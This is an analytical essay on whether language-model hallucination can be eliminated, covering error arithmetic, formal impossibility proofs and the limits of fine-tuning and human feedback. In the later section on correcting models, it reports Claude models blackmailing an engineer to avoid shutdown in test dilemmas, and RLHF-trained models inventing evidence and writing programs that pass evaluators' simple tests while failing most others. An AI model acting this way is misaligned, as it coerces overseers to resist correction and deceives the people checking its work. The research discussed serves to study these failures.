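| Chance that each claim is true | 10 claims | 100 claims | 1,000 claims |
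|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Claims in a real answer aren't independent. If a chatbot confuses two people with the same name, it will probably get the birthplace, the job and the employer wrong together. This leaves the average at one false claim per 100 but concentrates the false claims in fewer answers. With an accuracy of 99% per claim, the share of wholly true answers can be anywhere from zero, if every answer contains exactly one false claim, to 99%, if the claims in each answer are either all true or all false. Errors probably cluster more often than they spread out evenly, so 37% is more likely to be too low than too high.

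Very low error rates are also hard to demonstrate. If testers check N independent claims and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/N (at 95% confidence). Showing that a system makes fewer than one false claim in 10,000 therefore requires checking about 30,000 claims and finding no errors. For a single prompt in Humanity's First Exam, six right answers out of six are compatible with a failure rate of up to 39%.

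### Does the chance of a correct answer shrink with every token?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has used similar arithmetic since 2023 to argue that models which write one token at a time can't be made factual without a major redesign. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Each time the model picks a token, there is some probability e that the token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers.
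2. This probability is the same at every token, and the errors are independent.
3. Once an answer has left the set of correct answers, it can't return.
4. So an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as n grows.

On these premises, the chance of having no errors shrinks exponentially with length, while the expected number of errors grows only in proportion to it. People sometimes summarize this, incorrectly, as errors growing exponentially.

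The argument doesn't actually need independence. Let eₜ be the probability of going wrong at token t, given that everything before it was right. If there is no way back, then the probability that the whole answer is right is always

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

whether or not the errors are related. What LeCun needs is for these probabilities to stay at about the same level as the answer gets longer. If they fall fast enough, the product levels off. With eₜ = 0.01/t², for example, even an infinitely long answer would be entirely right about 98% of the time.

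The error rate is not constant from one token to the next. When a model with no record of Kalai's birthday writes "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on September 10.", nearly all the risk is in "September" and "10", and none is in the full stop. Explaining a simple point in 40 words may be no riskier than explaining it in 20. This weakens the link between length and error but doesn't remove it, because longer answers usually make more claims.

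Results from models that reason at length before replying are further evidence against the argument. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon with different amounts of reasoning. At low effort it produced an average of 29 reasoning tokens and got 90.9% of single tries right. At high effort it produced 6,616 and got 95.6% right. Suppose the visible reply added another 100 tokens in both cases, so that the model wrote about 50 times as much text at high effort. With the same error rate per token as at low effort, and no way to recover from an error, it would have got less than 1% right.

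The most likely explanation is that the premise about recovery is false for these models. A model can write a wrong step, then write that the step is wrong and replace it, all through ordinary next-token prediction. A model trained to do this still writes one token at a time, which is the feature LeCun blamed, even if one counts the training as a major redesign.

How well recovery works depends on the task. On mathematical and rule-following tasks, more reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's family score from 55.1% to 97.5%. On visual tasks, the score rose only from 66.8% to 69.9%. A model can redo a sum, but if it has misread a picture, further reasoning may build on the mistake. Reasoning also seems to help less with obscure facts, such as birthdays, because it can't supply a fact the model never saw. On AA-Omniscience, moving Claude Fable 5.2 from its high setting to its maximum raised accuracy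 only from 77% to 79%. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high, so more reasoning may even have made it more likely to guess.

A model can also reason correctly and still give a wrong answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases, mostly from small models, in which a model failed to carry out a simple text procedure correctly. In 42 of them, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

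The model also has to correct its mistakes before it replies. A false step in hidden reasoning does no harm if the model fixes it, but a false claim in the reply counts against the strict goal even if the next paragraph retracts it. Lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that chatbots invented, and correcting the citations afterward did little to help them. Humanity's First Exam mostly asks for short answers, so its results show that long reasoning can be accurate but don't show the same for long replies.

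LeCun's formula therefore fails as a prediction about tokens, but something close to it holds for the claims in a finished reply. This version doesn't depend on writing one token at a time. It applies equally to a person writing an encyclopedia entry with 100 claims and to the alternative architecture that LeCun favours. Authors and publishers reduce errors by checking drafts before publishing them. If a model's draft claims are independent and 99% accurate, a check must catch and correct about 99 of every 100 false claims, without introducing new ones, for 99% of 100-claim answers to be wholly true.

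## Mathematical arguments that some error is unavoidable

Better checking might make false claims very rare, but according to several published proofs, there are conditions under which no method can eliminate them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer et al., 2025) concludes from one such proof that "hallucination-free LLMs are mathematically impossible". The main theorems hold, but each applies only to a certain kind of model, question or world. Those conditions determine whether the theorems rule out a model that says only true and verifiable things.

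### Judging statements and writing them

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones. Arbitrary facts, such as what a stranger had for lunch, can't be deduced from similar facts about other people. The paper's example is a sentence about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because of its good reviews. A model that predicts text well should assign some probability to sentences like this, and such predictions are useful when a phone keyboard suggests "sandwich" after "tuna". But if the same model writes such sentences by sampling, nearly all of them will be false. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, follow from rules that a model can learn, and there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong.

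Kalai and colleagues later proved a more general theorem, which links writing valid statements to judging whether statements are valid. They divide a finite set of plausible statements into valid statements V and errors E, and assume that the training text comes from a distribution p that gives errors no probability. Pretraining produces a model p̂, whose error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to errors.

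Now use the model as a judge. Half of the test statements come from p, and the other half are random picks from E. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and otherwise rejects it. If the judge gets a share m of the test statements wrong, then

err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and the share of the training text that they make up. The proof goes as follows:

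1. The judge can make two kinds of mistake: accepting an error or rejecting a valid statement.
2. Each error turns up in the test with probability 1/(2|E|). If the judge accepts it, the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high. So the model's probability of writing an accepted error is at least twice the test's probability of containing one.
3. Suppose rejected valid statements make up a share r of the training text. They then make up r/2 of the test. The training text contains no errors, so r is also the share of all rejected statements in it, and the model must give rejected statements a total probability of at least r − δ.
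4. Little of that probability can go to valid statements. There are at most |V| of them, each with probability 1/|E| or less. At least r − δ − |V|/|E| therefore goes to errors.
5. Adding the results of steps 2 and 4 gives the theorem.

The model that spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays comes very close to this bound. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, which is just below the threshold of 1/364 set by the 364 wrong dates, so the judge rejects all 365. The judge's only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes m one half. It accepts nothing, so δ is zero. The theorem therefore gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, and the actual rate is 364/365. Both round to 99.7%.

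Now suppose that fine-tuning makes the model always reply "I don't know", a valid reply that the training text never contained. The model makes no errors, and the theorem allows this because δ is 1, which makes the right-hand side negative.

The argument therefore depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to keep it small. Suppose the accepted statements make up 70% of the training text but the model gives them only 60% of its probability. Multiplying all their probabilities by one factor, and shrinking the rest to match, would lower the average penalty, so training can still easily improve the model. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training penalty as that factor changes.

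A judge can also make errors that a better model would avoid. Trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. After "completely out of", such a model can't use the "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind". On a test with equal numbers of each, it must be wrong at least half the time. A model that uses the whole sentence doesn't have this limitation. OpenAI gives a more recent example. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it replies, spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

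### Facts that appear only once

Even a better model can't work out an arbitrary fact that its training text never stated. To estimate how often such facts will come up, Kalai and Vempala used a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If you remove one example at random from the training text, its fact will be missing from the rest exactly when it appeared only once. So the share of examples whose fact appears once is a good estimate of the chance that the next example will contain a fact that isn't in the training text.

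Kalai and colleagues combine this with the theorem about judging. In their setting, each question has one right answer, which is random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know". It gives no information about an unseen answer, which might as well be picked after training ends. The judge can therefore do no better than chance on unseen questions, and doubling its 50% failure rate gives the whole unseen share.

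Let N be the number of training examples, s the share whose fact appears once, and |E| now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The proof in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues shows that, with probability at least 99%,

err ≥ s − 2/|E| − 6 ln(300N)/√N − δ

Suppose a model trains on 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20% of them state a birthday that no other example mentions. Each person has 364 wrong dates, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.55%. The third term is 6 × 24.1/10,000, or 1.45%. If the model is calibrated, so that δ is zero, subtracting both terms from 20% gives a false birthday in at least 18.0% of its responses. The supplement also gives an example of a calibrated model with an error rate of at most 20.1%, again with probability 99%, so the lower bound could not be much higher in this case. With only 300,000 examples, the third term alone would be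 about 20%, and the bound would no longer guarantee any errors.

The constructed model also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text isn't enough. It remembers every answer it has seen. On an unseen question, it answers "I don't know" at the rate that answer appears in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. People who write about someone's birthday usually know the date. A calibrated model gives a date as often as they do, but it has to guess when it hasn't seen the answer.

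More text may not help much either. Kalai and Vempala note that in many natural collections, a roughly constant share of items appears only once, however large the collection grows. The minutes of a town meeting, for example, may contain facts that nobody ever repeats. Capital cities appear so often that the bound implies no minimum error rate for them, and models rarely get them wrong.

Kalai and Vempala stress that none of this makes hallucination inevitable. The bound applies to calibrated models, which is roughly what pretraining produces, and later training can change that calibration. OpenAI's 2025 version of the argument includes an example of a system that never hallucinates because it answers only with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

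Abstention reduces coverage, though. In the birthday example, about 20% of new questions concern people whose birthdays are not in the model's training data. Even a model that identifies all of these can answer only about 80% of questions without guessing. If up to 1% of its answers may be wrong, it can add a few guesses and answer about 81%. A model with no other source of birthdays therefore cannot meet the graded goal with κ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 on these questions, whether or not it is calibrated.

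### Does giving up calibration help?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, studied models that need not be calibrated. They use Kalai and Vempala's setting and define a model's innovation rate as the probability it gives to statements outside its training text. There are at most K true statements and a far larger number |U| of unseen ones, each equally likely to be true given the training text. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements will mostly produce false ones, and one that concentrates on a few has no way to choose the true ones.

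If there are a million truths and a trillion unseen statements, the result implies a 99% chance that at least 99.99% of the probability a model assigns to unseen statements goes to false ones. Only a model that never goes beyond the statements in its training text is guaranteed to avoid hallucination.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for facts such as what a stranger ate for lunch, but it fails for arithmetic, because a calculator can produce a sum that nobody has ever written down and be right every time. Das and Srivastava also suggest that feedback on a model's outputs might reduce hallucination without stopping innovation.

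Their experiment gives only weak support for applying the result more widely. They trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether each output could be a review. The share of bad outputs closely followed the innovation rate. But simple word-sequence models mostly produce gibberish, as Kalai and Vempala point out, so the judges were probably assessing coherence more than truth.

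### The diagonal argument

The best-known claim that hallucination is inevitable comes from Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. Their proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models in some class, including each model at every stage of its training, and list all possible questions. Then define a world in which the first model is wrong about the first question, the second model about the second question, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it might look like this:

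| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth in this world | no | no | yes |

The true answer to question n is defined to differ from model n's answer, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. If questions can have many possible answers, the true answer to question n can instead be defined to differ from the answers of all the first n models. Model 1 is then wrong about every question, model 2 about every question from the second onward, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong infinitely often. Adding parameters, data or a second model to check the first doesn't prevent these errors, because the result is still a computable function and the same construction works against it.

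The proof starts with a list of models and then builds a world in which they all fail. It doesn't show that every model fails in our world. The truth in the constructed world is computable, so some program answers every question in it correctly, but that program isn't on the list. Xu and colleagues also prove that every model fails in some world, but that world can be different for each model. They conclude that real models must hallucinate because "the formal world is a part of the real world". This is the weakest step, since a model that fails in some possible world doesn't necessarily fail in ours.

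The definitions also give each question exactly one correct answer, so "I don't know" counts as wrong unless it is that answer. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They also accept that their theorem doesn't apply to models with outside knowledge, such as a database, because these models learn about the world from more than example questions and answers.

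Some versions of the argument use real-world problems, such as the halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Suppose a model always answered yes or no and was wrong about only finitely many programs. Someone could add a table of the right answers for those programs and so solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible in 1936. Mohsin and colleagues therefore conclude that the model must be wrong about infinitely many programs. This limit does not apply to a model that may say "I can't tell".

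Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects that real models read and write text of limited length. This makes the number of possible questions finite, so in theory a model could learn all the answers. That is a long way from practical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Still, the objection shows that the infinity in the theorem comes from an idealization.

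### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept and strengthen the diagonal argument, but deny that it explains the errors people see. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets the first 40 questions right and the rest wrong makes infinitely many errors, but the chance that it gets any given user's question wrong is 1/2⁴⁰, or less than one in a trillion.

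Suzuki and colleagues prove that the right training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and advance knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be. The length condition matters because there are only finitely many inputs below any given length. If nearly all questions are that short, a model can in principle learn the answer to almost every question likely to come up. Suzuki and colleagues argue that where hallucination is a practical problem, the cause must be the data or the algorithm.

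This is a good reply to the diagonal argument, but "enough" data may be an enormous amount. Suzuki and colleagues assume nothing about how the answer to one question relates to the answer to another, so a model has to see nearly every question people might ask. The model in the birthday example has trained on 100 million examples, and about one in five new questions is still about a fact it hasn't seen. By this standard it doesn't have enough data, and birthdays that were never published can't be collected.

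Bowen Xu argues that the guarantee works only if future questions resemble the training data, which they may not in an open world. Xu cites Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that has been fed every morning and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. On this view, a system that generalizes will sometimes be wrong, and one that answers "I don't know" to everything outside its records is no better than a database.

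That is a reasonable point about predictions, but Xu's own example suggests a third option. Xu argues that a system that knows that 1 + 1 = 2 and that x × 2 = x + x should be able to answer "what is 1 × 2?" It should, and it can do so by deduction, without guessing. A system could limit itself to its records and what strictly follows from them, and still answer many questions that aren't in those records.

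### Generation in the limit

The third family of proofs starts from a positive result about a game that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan analysed in 2024. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) describes and extends this game. A "language" here is any infinite set of strings, such as all the true statements in some possible world. The player is an algorithm that knows which languages are possible. An opponent secretly picks one and reveals its strings one at a time, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the algorithm must produce a string from the same language that the opponent hasn't yet shown. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many errors.

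Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can always learn to produce valid strings from examples of a language if the collection of possible languages is countable, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This was surprising because work in the 1960s and 1980s had shown that identifying the language from such examples is often impossible.

For example, suppose the possible languages are the integers from 0 upward, from −1 upward, from −2 upward and so on, plus the set of all integers. An algorithm that always outputs a number larger than any in its examples will never be wrong. But it can't determine whether the language has a lowest number. If the lowest example so far is −7, then −8 might come next or might never appear.

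This matters only when the algorithm also needs breadth, meaning that from some point on it must be ready to produce every valid number and no invalid one. If it includes −8 before seeing it and the numbers stop at −7, it will be wrong. If it always waits for the next number to appear and there is no lowest one, it will never be ready to produce all the integers. Alkis Kalavasis, Anay Mehrotra and Grigoris Velegkas proved a trade-off of this kind. OpenAI summarizes this line of work as showing that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data will either produce invalid outputs or miss part of the valid range.

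The trade-off is less severe if one measures breadth as the share of the language that the algorithm produces at some point in the game. Panigrahi and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Fan Wei found an algorithm that reaches a share of one half for every countable collection of languages and still makes only finitely many errors. No algorithm can guarantee more, because it can't repeat strings that the opponent has already shown, and the opponent may show half of the language's strings first.

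Panigrahi and colleagues then consider errors that never stop but stay below a certain rate. For example, an algorithm that is wrong at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes 1,000 errors in the first million steps, or 0.1%, and the rate keeps falling towards zero. They prove that for some collections an algorithm must keep making errors forever, but the rate can fall to zero in this way. For any rate above zero, such as 5%, there is also a collection for which that rate is the lowest an algorithm can achieve. For some collections, the opponent can prevent an algorithm from ever producing a valid string.

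These harder collections are all uncountable, which limits their practical importance. Computer programs are finite texts, so there are only countably many. Any collection whose languages can each be recognized by a program is therefore countable, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan's positive result covers it.

The positive result has practical limits too. The number of errors is finite but may be huge, and nobody watching the game can tell when the last one has happened. The algorithm also chooses what to produce, so in the integer example it can name ever larger numbers forever. A chatbot with the same freedom could respond to every question about a birthday with a new true statement about arithmetic. The game has no questions, so it doesn't test coverage as the strict goal defines it.

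### When memory runs out

A model can also make errors about facts in its training text. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, study a model that has seen every fact and only has to tell these facts from a vastly larger number of plausible falsehoods. Like phone numbers, the facts follow no pattern, and the model doesn't have enough memory to store them all exactly.

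One might expect such a model to forget some facts or to become less sure of all of them. Guo and Li prove that, under the usual logarithmic penalty, the best use of limited memory is to give every fact the same high confidence and most falsehoods none. The remaining falsehoods, a share q of the total, get exactly the same confidence as the facts. As falsehoods come to outnumber facts overwhelmingly, the memory this requires approaches

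log₂(1/q) bits per fact

With 10 bits per fact, the model accepts one falsehood in 1,024, and each extra bit halves that share. The model also accepts every fact it has stored, and it cannot distinguish those facts from the falsehoods it accepts.

Raising the confidence threshold doesn't help, because the accepted falsehoods get the same scores as the facts. But if the model is allowed to reject half of the facts, the same 10 bits per fact reduce the share of accepted falsehoods to about one in four million. As the number of possible falsehoods grows without limit, the model must either reject everything or have unlimited memory to avoid accepting any of them.

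Guo and Li tested this on small networks that had to recognize a list of 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. There are about 1.7 × 10²¹ such strings, and storing the list exactly would take about 58 bits per listed string. With 10 bits per listed string, a model would accept about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ strings that aren't on the list. The networks gave most unlisted strings a confidence near zero, but some scored as high as listed ones, as the theory predicts. In one comparison, the networks used only about 12% more information than the theoretical minimum for their error rates.

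Guo and Li also fine-tuned a pretrained model with two billion parameters on 10,000 invented ID numbers or real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. The model came within 14% to 22% of the theoretical minimum. Pretraining made it learn faster but didn't noticeably improve the trade-off between memory and errors.

It is harder to say how much this matters for the largest models, which have far more parameters. Guo and Li argue that the memory available for arbitrary facts is much smaller than the parameter count suggests, because language and reasoning compete for the same space. This is plausible, but their experiments don't measure how much memory a commercial chatbot devotes to, for example, book titles. Too little memory for titles would help explain why models invent references. Guo and Li expect retrieval to help because an outside store of facts removes the limit.

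### What each proof rules out

| Result | What it rules out | What gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that appear once | Both the strict goal and a low ε, for a calibrated pretrained model asked about arbitrary facts | Abstaining, which reduces coverage, or an outside source |
| Diagonal argument | One model that answers every question correctly in every possible world | A fixed set of questions, abstaining or outside knowledge |
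| Trade-off with breadth | Being ready to state every truth and no falsehood after learning only from true examples | Settling for part of the truth |
| Limited memory | The strict goal, for a model that must recall more patternless facts than it can store | An outside store of facts |

None of these results rules out even the strict goal when Q is a finite set of questions whose answers are on record. OpenAI's database and calculator would meet the goal's first and third conditions if the records were correct and covered at least a share κ of the questions. To meet the second condition, the system would also have to show the reader where each answer came from, a requirement that none of the proofs addresses.

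These arguments rule out the graded goal in fewer cases, because it allows some errors. The diagonal argument is compatible with it, since the errors that argument guarantees can be arbitrarily rare. The main obstacle is the once-seen facts. If the training text neither contains nor implies the answers to a fifth of the questions in Q, no change to the training method will let a model answer 90% of the questions in Q with only 1% of its claims false. The model would need another source for the missing answers.

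## Why correcting models by example and human feedback may not be enough

If a chatbot gives a wrong date for Kalai's birthday, its developer can add the right date to the fine-tuning data, or train the model on ratings that mark the wrong answer down. Developers have made a great many corrections of this kind, and their models have become more accurate. The argument that this will never produce a model that says only true things has four premises:

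1. There is no limit to the number of possible falsehoods, but developers can make only so many corrections.
2. Correcting one falsehood often leaves closely related ones in place.
3. Human raters reward answers that convince them, and some of those answers are false.
4. Teaching a model facts that it didn't already hold can encourage it to guess.

The conclusion is that a model corrected by examples and ratings will always have some falsehoods left.

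### Unlimited falsehoods, limited corrections

Each person's birthday has 364 wrong dates, so there are 364 million possible false statements about the birthdays of a million people. The total number of possible falsehoods is unlimited, because a sentence can always have another clause. Even the millions of examples used to fine-tune current systems are few by comparison. Anthropic has the same difficulty when it trains Claude to behave well. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write that they "obviously can't enumerate and train on every possible scenario" in which Claude might misbehave.

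This premise is true but doesn't prove much by itself, because one correction can remove many falsehoods. A model's probabilities for Kalai's birthday add up to 1, so if training raises the probability of the true date from 1/365 to 99%, only 1% is left for the other 364 dates combined. Corrections can also teach a general method, just as a child can learn to add without a teacher marking every possible wrong sum.

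That reply works less well for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, because each person's birthday needs a separate correction. Still, any fixed set of questions involves a finite number of facts. How much the first premise matters depends on how far each correction generalizes.

### How far a correction spreads

Early research on editing models changed one fact at a time. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that locates the parameters most involved in recalling a fact and alters them. After one such edit, a model would continue text as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues tested whether such edits also changed related facts. If a model learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son, for example, it should also say that Jack is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. On a test with 5,000 edits, the editing methods often failed to make the related changes.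 Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

Many edits don't fix even the fact they target. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Wanli Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that editing methods succeeded 38.5% of the time in realistic question answering, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. The results differed mainly because the earlier tests gave the model the correct preceding tokens at each step, so a wrong first word couldn't cause later errors.

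Fine-tuning has a similar problem, known as the reversal curse. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented statements such as "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of Abyssal Melodies". When they asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the models were no more likely to give Hawthorne's name than a random one. They also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities, and it could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time.

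The training objective helps explain this. Training on the example raises the probability of "Abyssal Melodies" after "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of", but it doesn't directly raise the probability of "Uriah Hawthorne" after a question about *Abyssal Melodies*.

Language models can reason from "A is B" to "B is A", because they do so easily when the first statement is in the prompt. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models usually made such reversals and simple deductions more reliably when the facts were in the prompt than when the same facts were taught by fine-tuning. They also found a partial remedy: have a model write out what follows from each new fact, and add those statements to the fine-tuning data. A developer can use this method to make a correction apply more widely.

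Developers also have to correct habits, such as inventing references. Kutasov and colleagues ran the most informative recent experiments on correcting behaviour, although these concern misconduct, not factual errors. They tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas, including one in which an AI agent is about to be shut down and could blackmail an engineer to prevent it.

Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists temptations very similar to those in the test lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data brought it down to about 1%. But training on cases like the test didn't reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations.

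Another set of examples matched the 1% result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the resulting model did better in the audits. In these conversations, the AI advised a person facing a dilemma rather than facing one itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. The misconduct rate was 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though few if any of the stories involved blackmail.

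The difference also showed up in Anthropic's products. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test, and the model almost never used blackmail when tested. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training.

What a model learns from a correction also depends on its earlier training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discussed how each model was meant to behave. After identical fine-tuning, two models could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had seen. So a developer can't tell from a correction alone how broadly a model will apply it.

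Anthropic has not solved this problem. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character had often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The second premise is therefore true of many corrections but not all. Explanations and principles seem to generalize further than bare examples. This gives some hope of correcting bad habits, since a model could apply "don't invent references" to references it wasn't trained on. There is less hope of correcting factual errors this way, because a model can't work out when Kalai was born from a principle.

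### Raters reward what convinces them

The third premise is that some corrections make matters worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on reading comprehension and programming in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, who could see the passage, each had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew the programming language each had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

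The evaluators judged each model's output before and after training on human feedback. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one reward model on people's judgements of similar arguments, and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest of an average of 34 available tests. This stood in for human ratings, because their students typically tested programs with only two or three simple cases.

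The training barely improved the models' correctness in any of the three settings, but it made evaluators approve more of the output, including more of the wrong output:

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
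| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In the first setting, the evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, worse than chance. They spent at least as long on the trained models' output as on the originals', so they weren't being lazy.

Wen and colleagues also found that the original reading model often invented evidence, some of it nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and included made-up statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests, but such programs usually failed the evaluator's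 first test.

These numbers are probably too high. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reading model received only the opening of each passage during training, because the limit was around 480 tokens and the passages average about 5,000. Using GPT-4o as a judge, they estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the passage. Training under these conditions could make the model's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

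Chandna and colleagues then reran the general-preferences setting. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could fit it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% at the end of the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy still didn't return, so the effect seems fragile. They didn't repeat the human part of the study or rerun the other two settings.

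Wen and colleagues replied that they limited the information on purpose, because real raters don't have time to read long sources either. That is a fair point about raters, but it doesn't explain why the model shouldn't be able to read the passage. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on their users' feedback. Together, the two papers suggest that human feedback rewards truth when raters can check it and persuasiveness when they can't. The second case matters more for this goal, because anyone who could easily check a claim about an obscure court case would have less need of a chatbot to find it.

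In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues trained the same models but rewarded them for correctness, using the answer key and the full set of program tests. Correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong output increased much less than before. In the reading task, the arguments became less convincing, and evaluators more often said they were unsure. The reward therefore caused the problem, and fine-tuning with a better one avoided most of it.

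Human feedback training can also disturb calibration. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report compared the model before and after this training on a set of multiple-choice questions. The average gap between the probability the model gave its answers and the share that were right grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. This fits the third premise, since raters tend to favour assertive answers. But human raters can't be the only cause, because Yu and colleagues found that fine-tuning with rewards for correct answers also harms calibration. Losing calibration doesn't necessarily make a model less truthful, since the lower bound on errors about once-seen facts applies only to calibrated models, but it does deprive developers of a useful signal of which answers to hold back.

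### New facts can encourage guessing

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that filling a gap in a model's knowledge by training it on the missing fact can make it worse at recalling facts it already had.

The researchers used PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized Google model, and questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions. Each time they took one greedy answer and 16 random ones, which gave 170 answers per question. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, as happened with 36% of the facts. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally large sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts, and tested the copies on other questions.

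The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At first they did little harm, because the model had hardly learned any of them. As training continued and it did learn them, accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple formula fits the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the fine-tuning examples that are known facts the model answers correctly in training, and u is the same share for unknown facts. Learning unknown facts that make up a tenth of the examples therefore lowers accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points.

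The damage was greatest when all the examples were unknown facts and training continued until the model had learned every one. On test questions that the model had always answered correctly under greedy decoding before fine-tuning, accuracy fell to 56%, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Learning unknown facts about where places are could also increase errors on questions about who founded an organization, so confusion between similar facts doesn't fully explain the damage. The habit of answering without knowing spread more readily than corrections to single facts did.

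Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to produce answers that its existing knowledge didn't support. They cite a finding that fine-tuned models answer unfamiliar questions the way their training examples answered such questions. If those examples always contain a definite answer, the model will give one too. There may also be a more mechanical cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that names a model had just learned as answers became more probable even in unrelated contexts.

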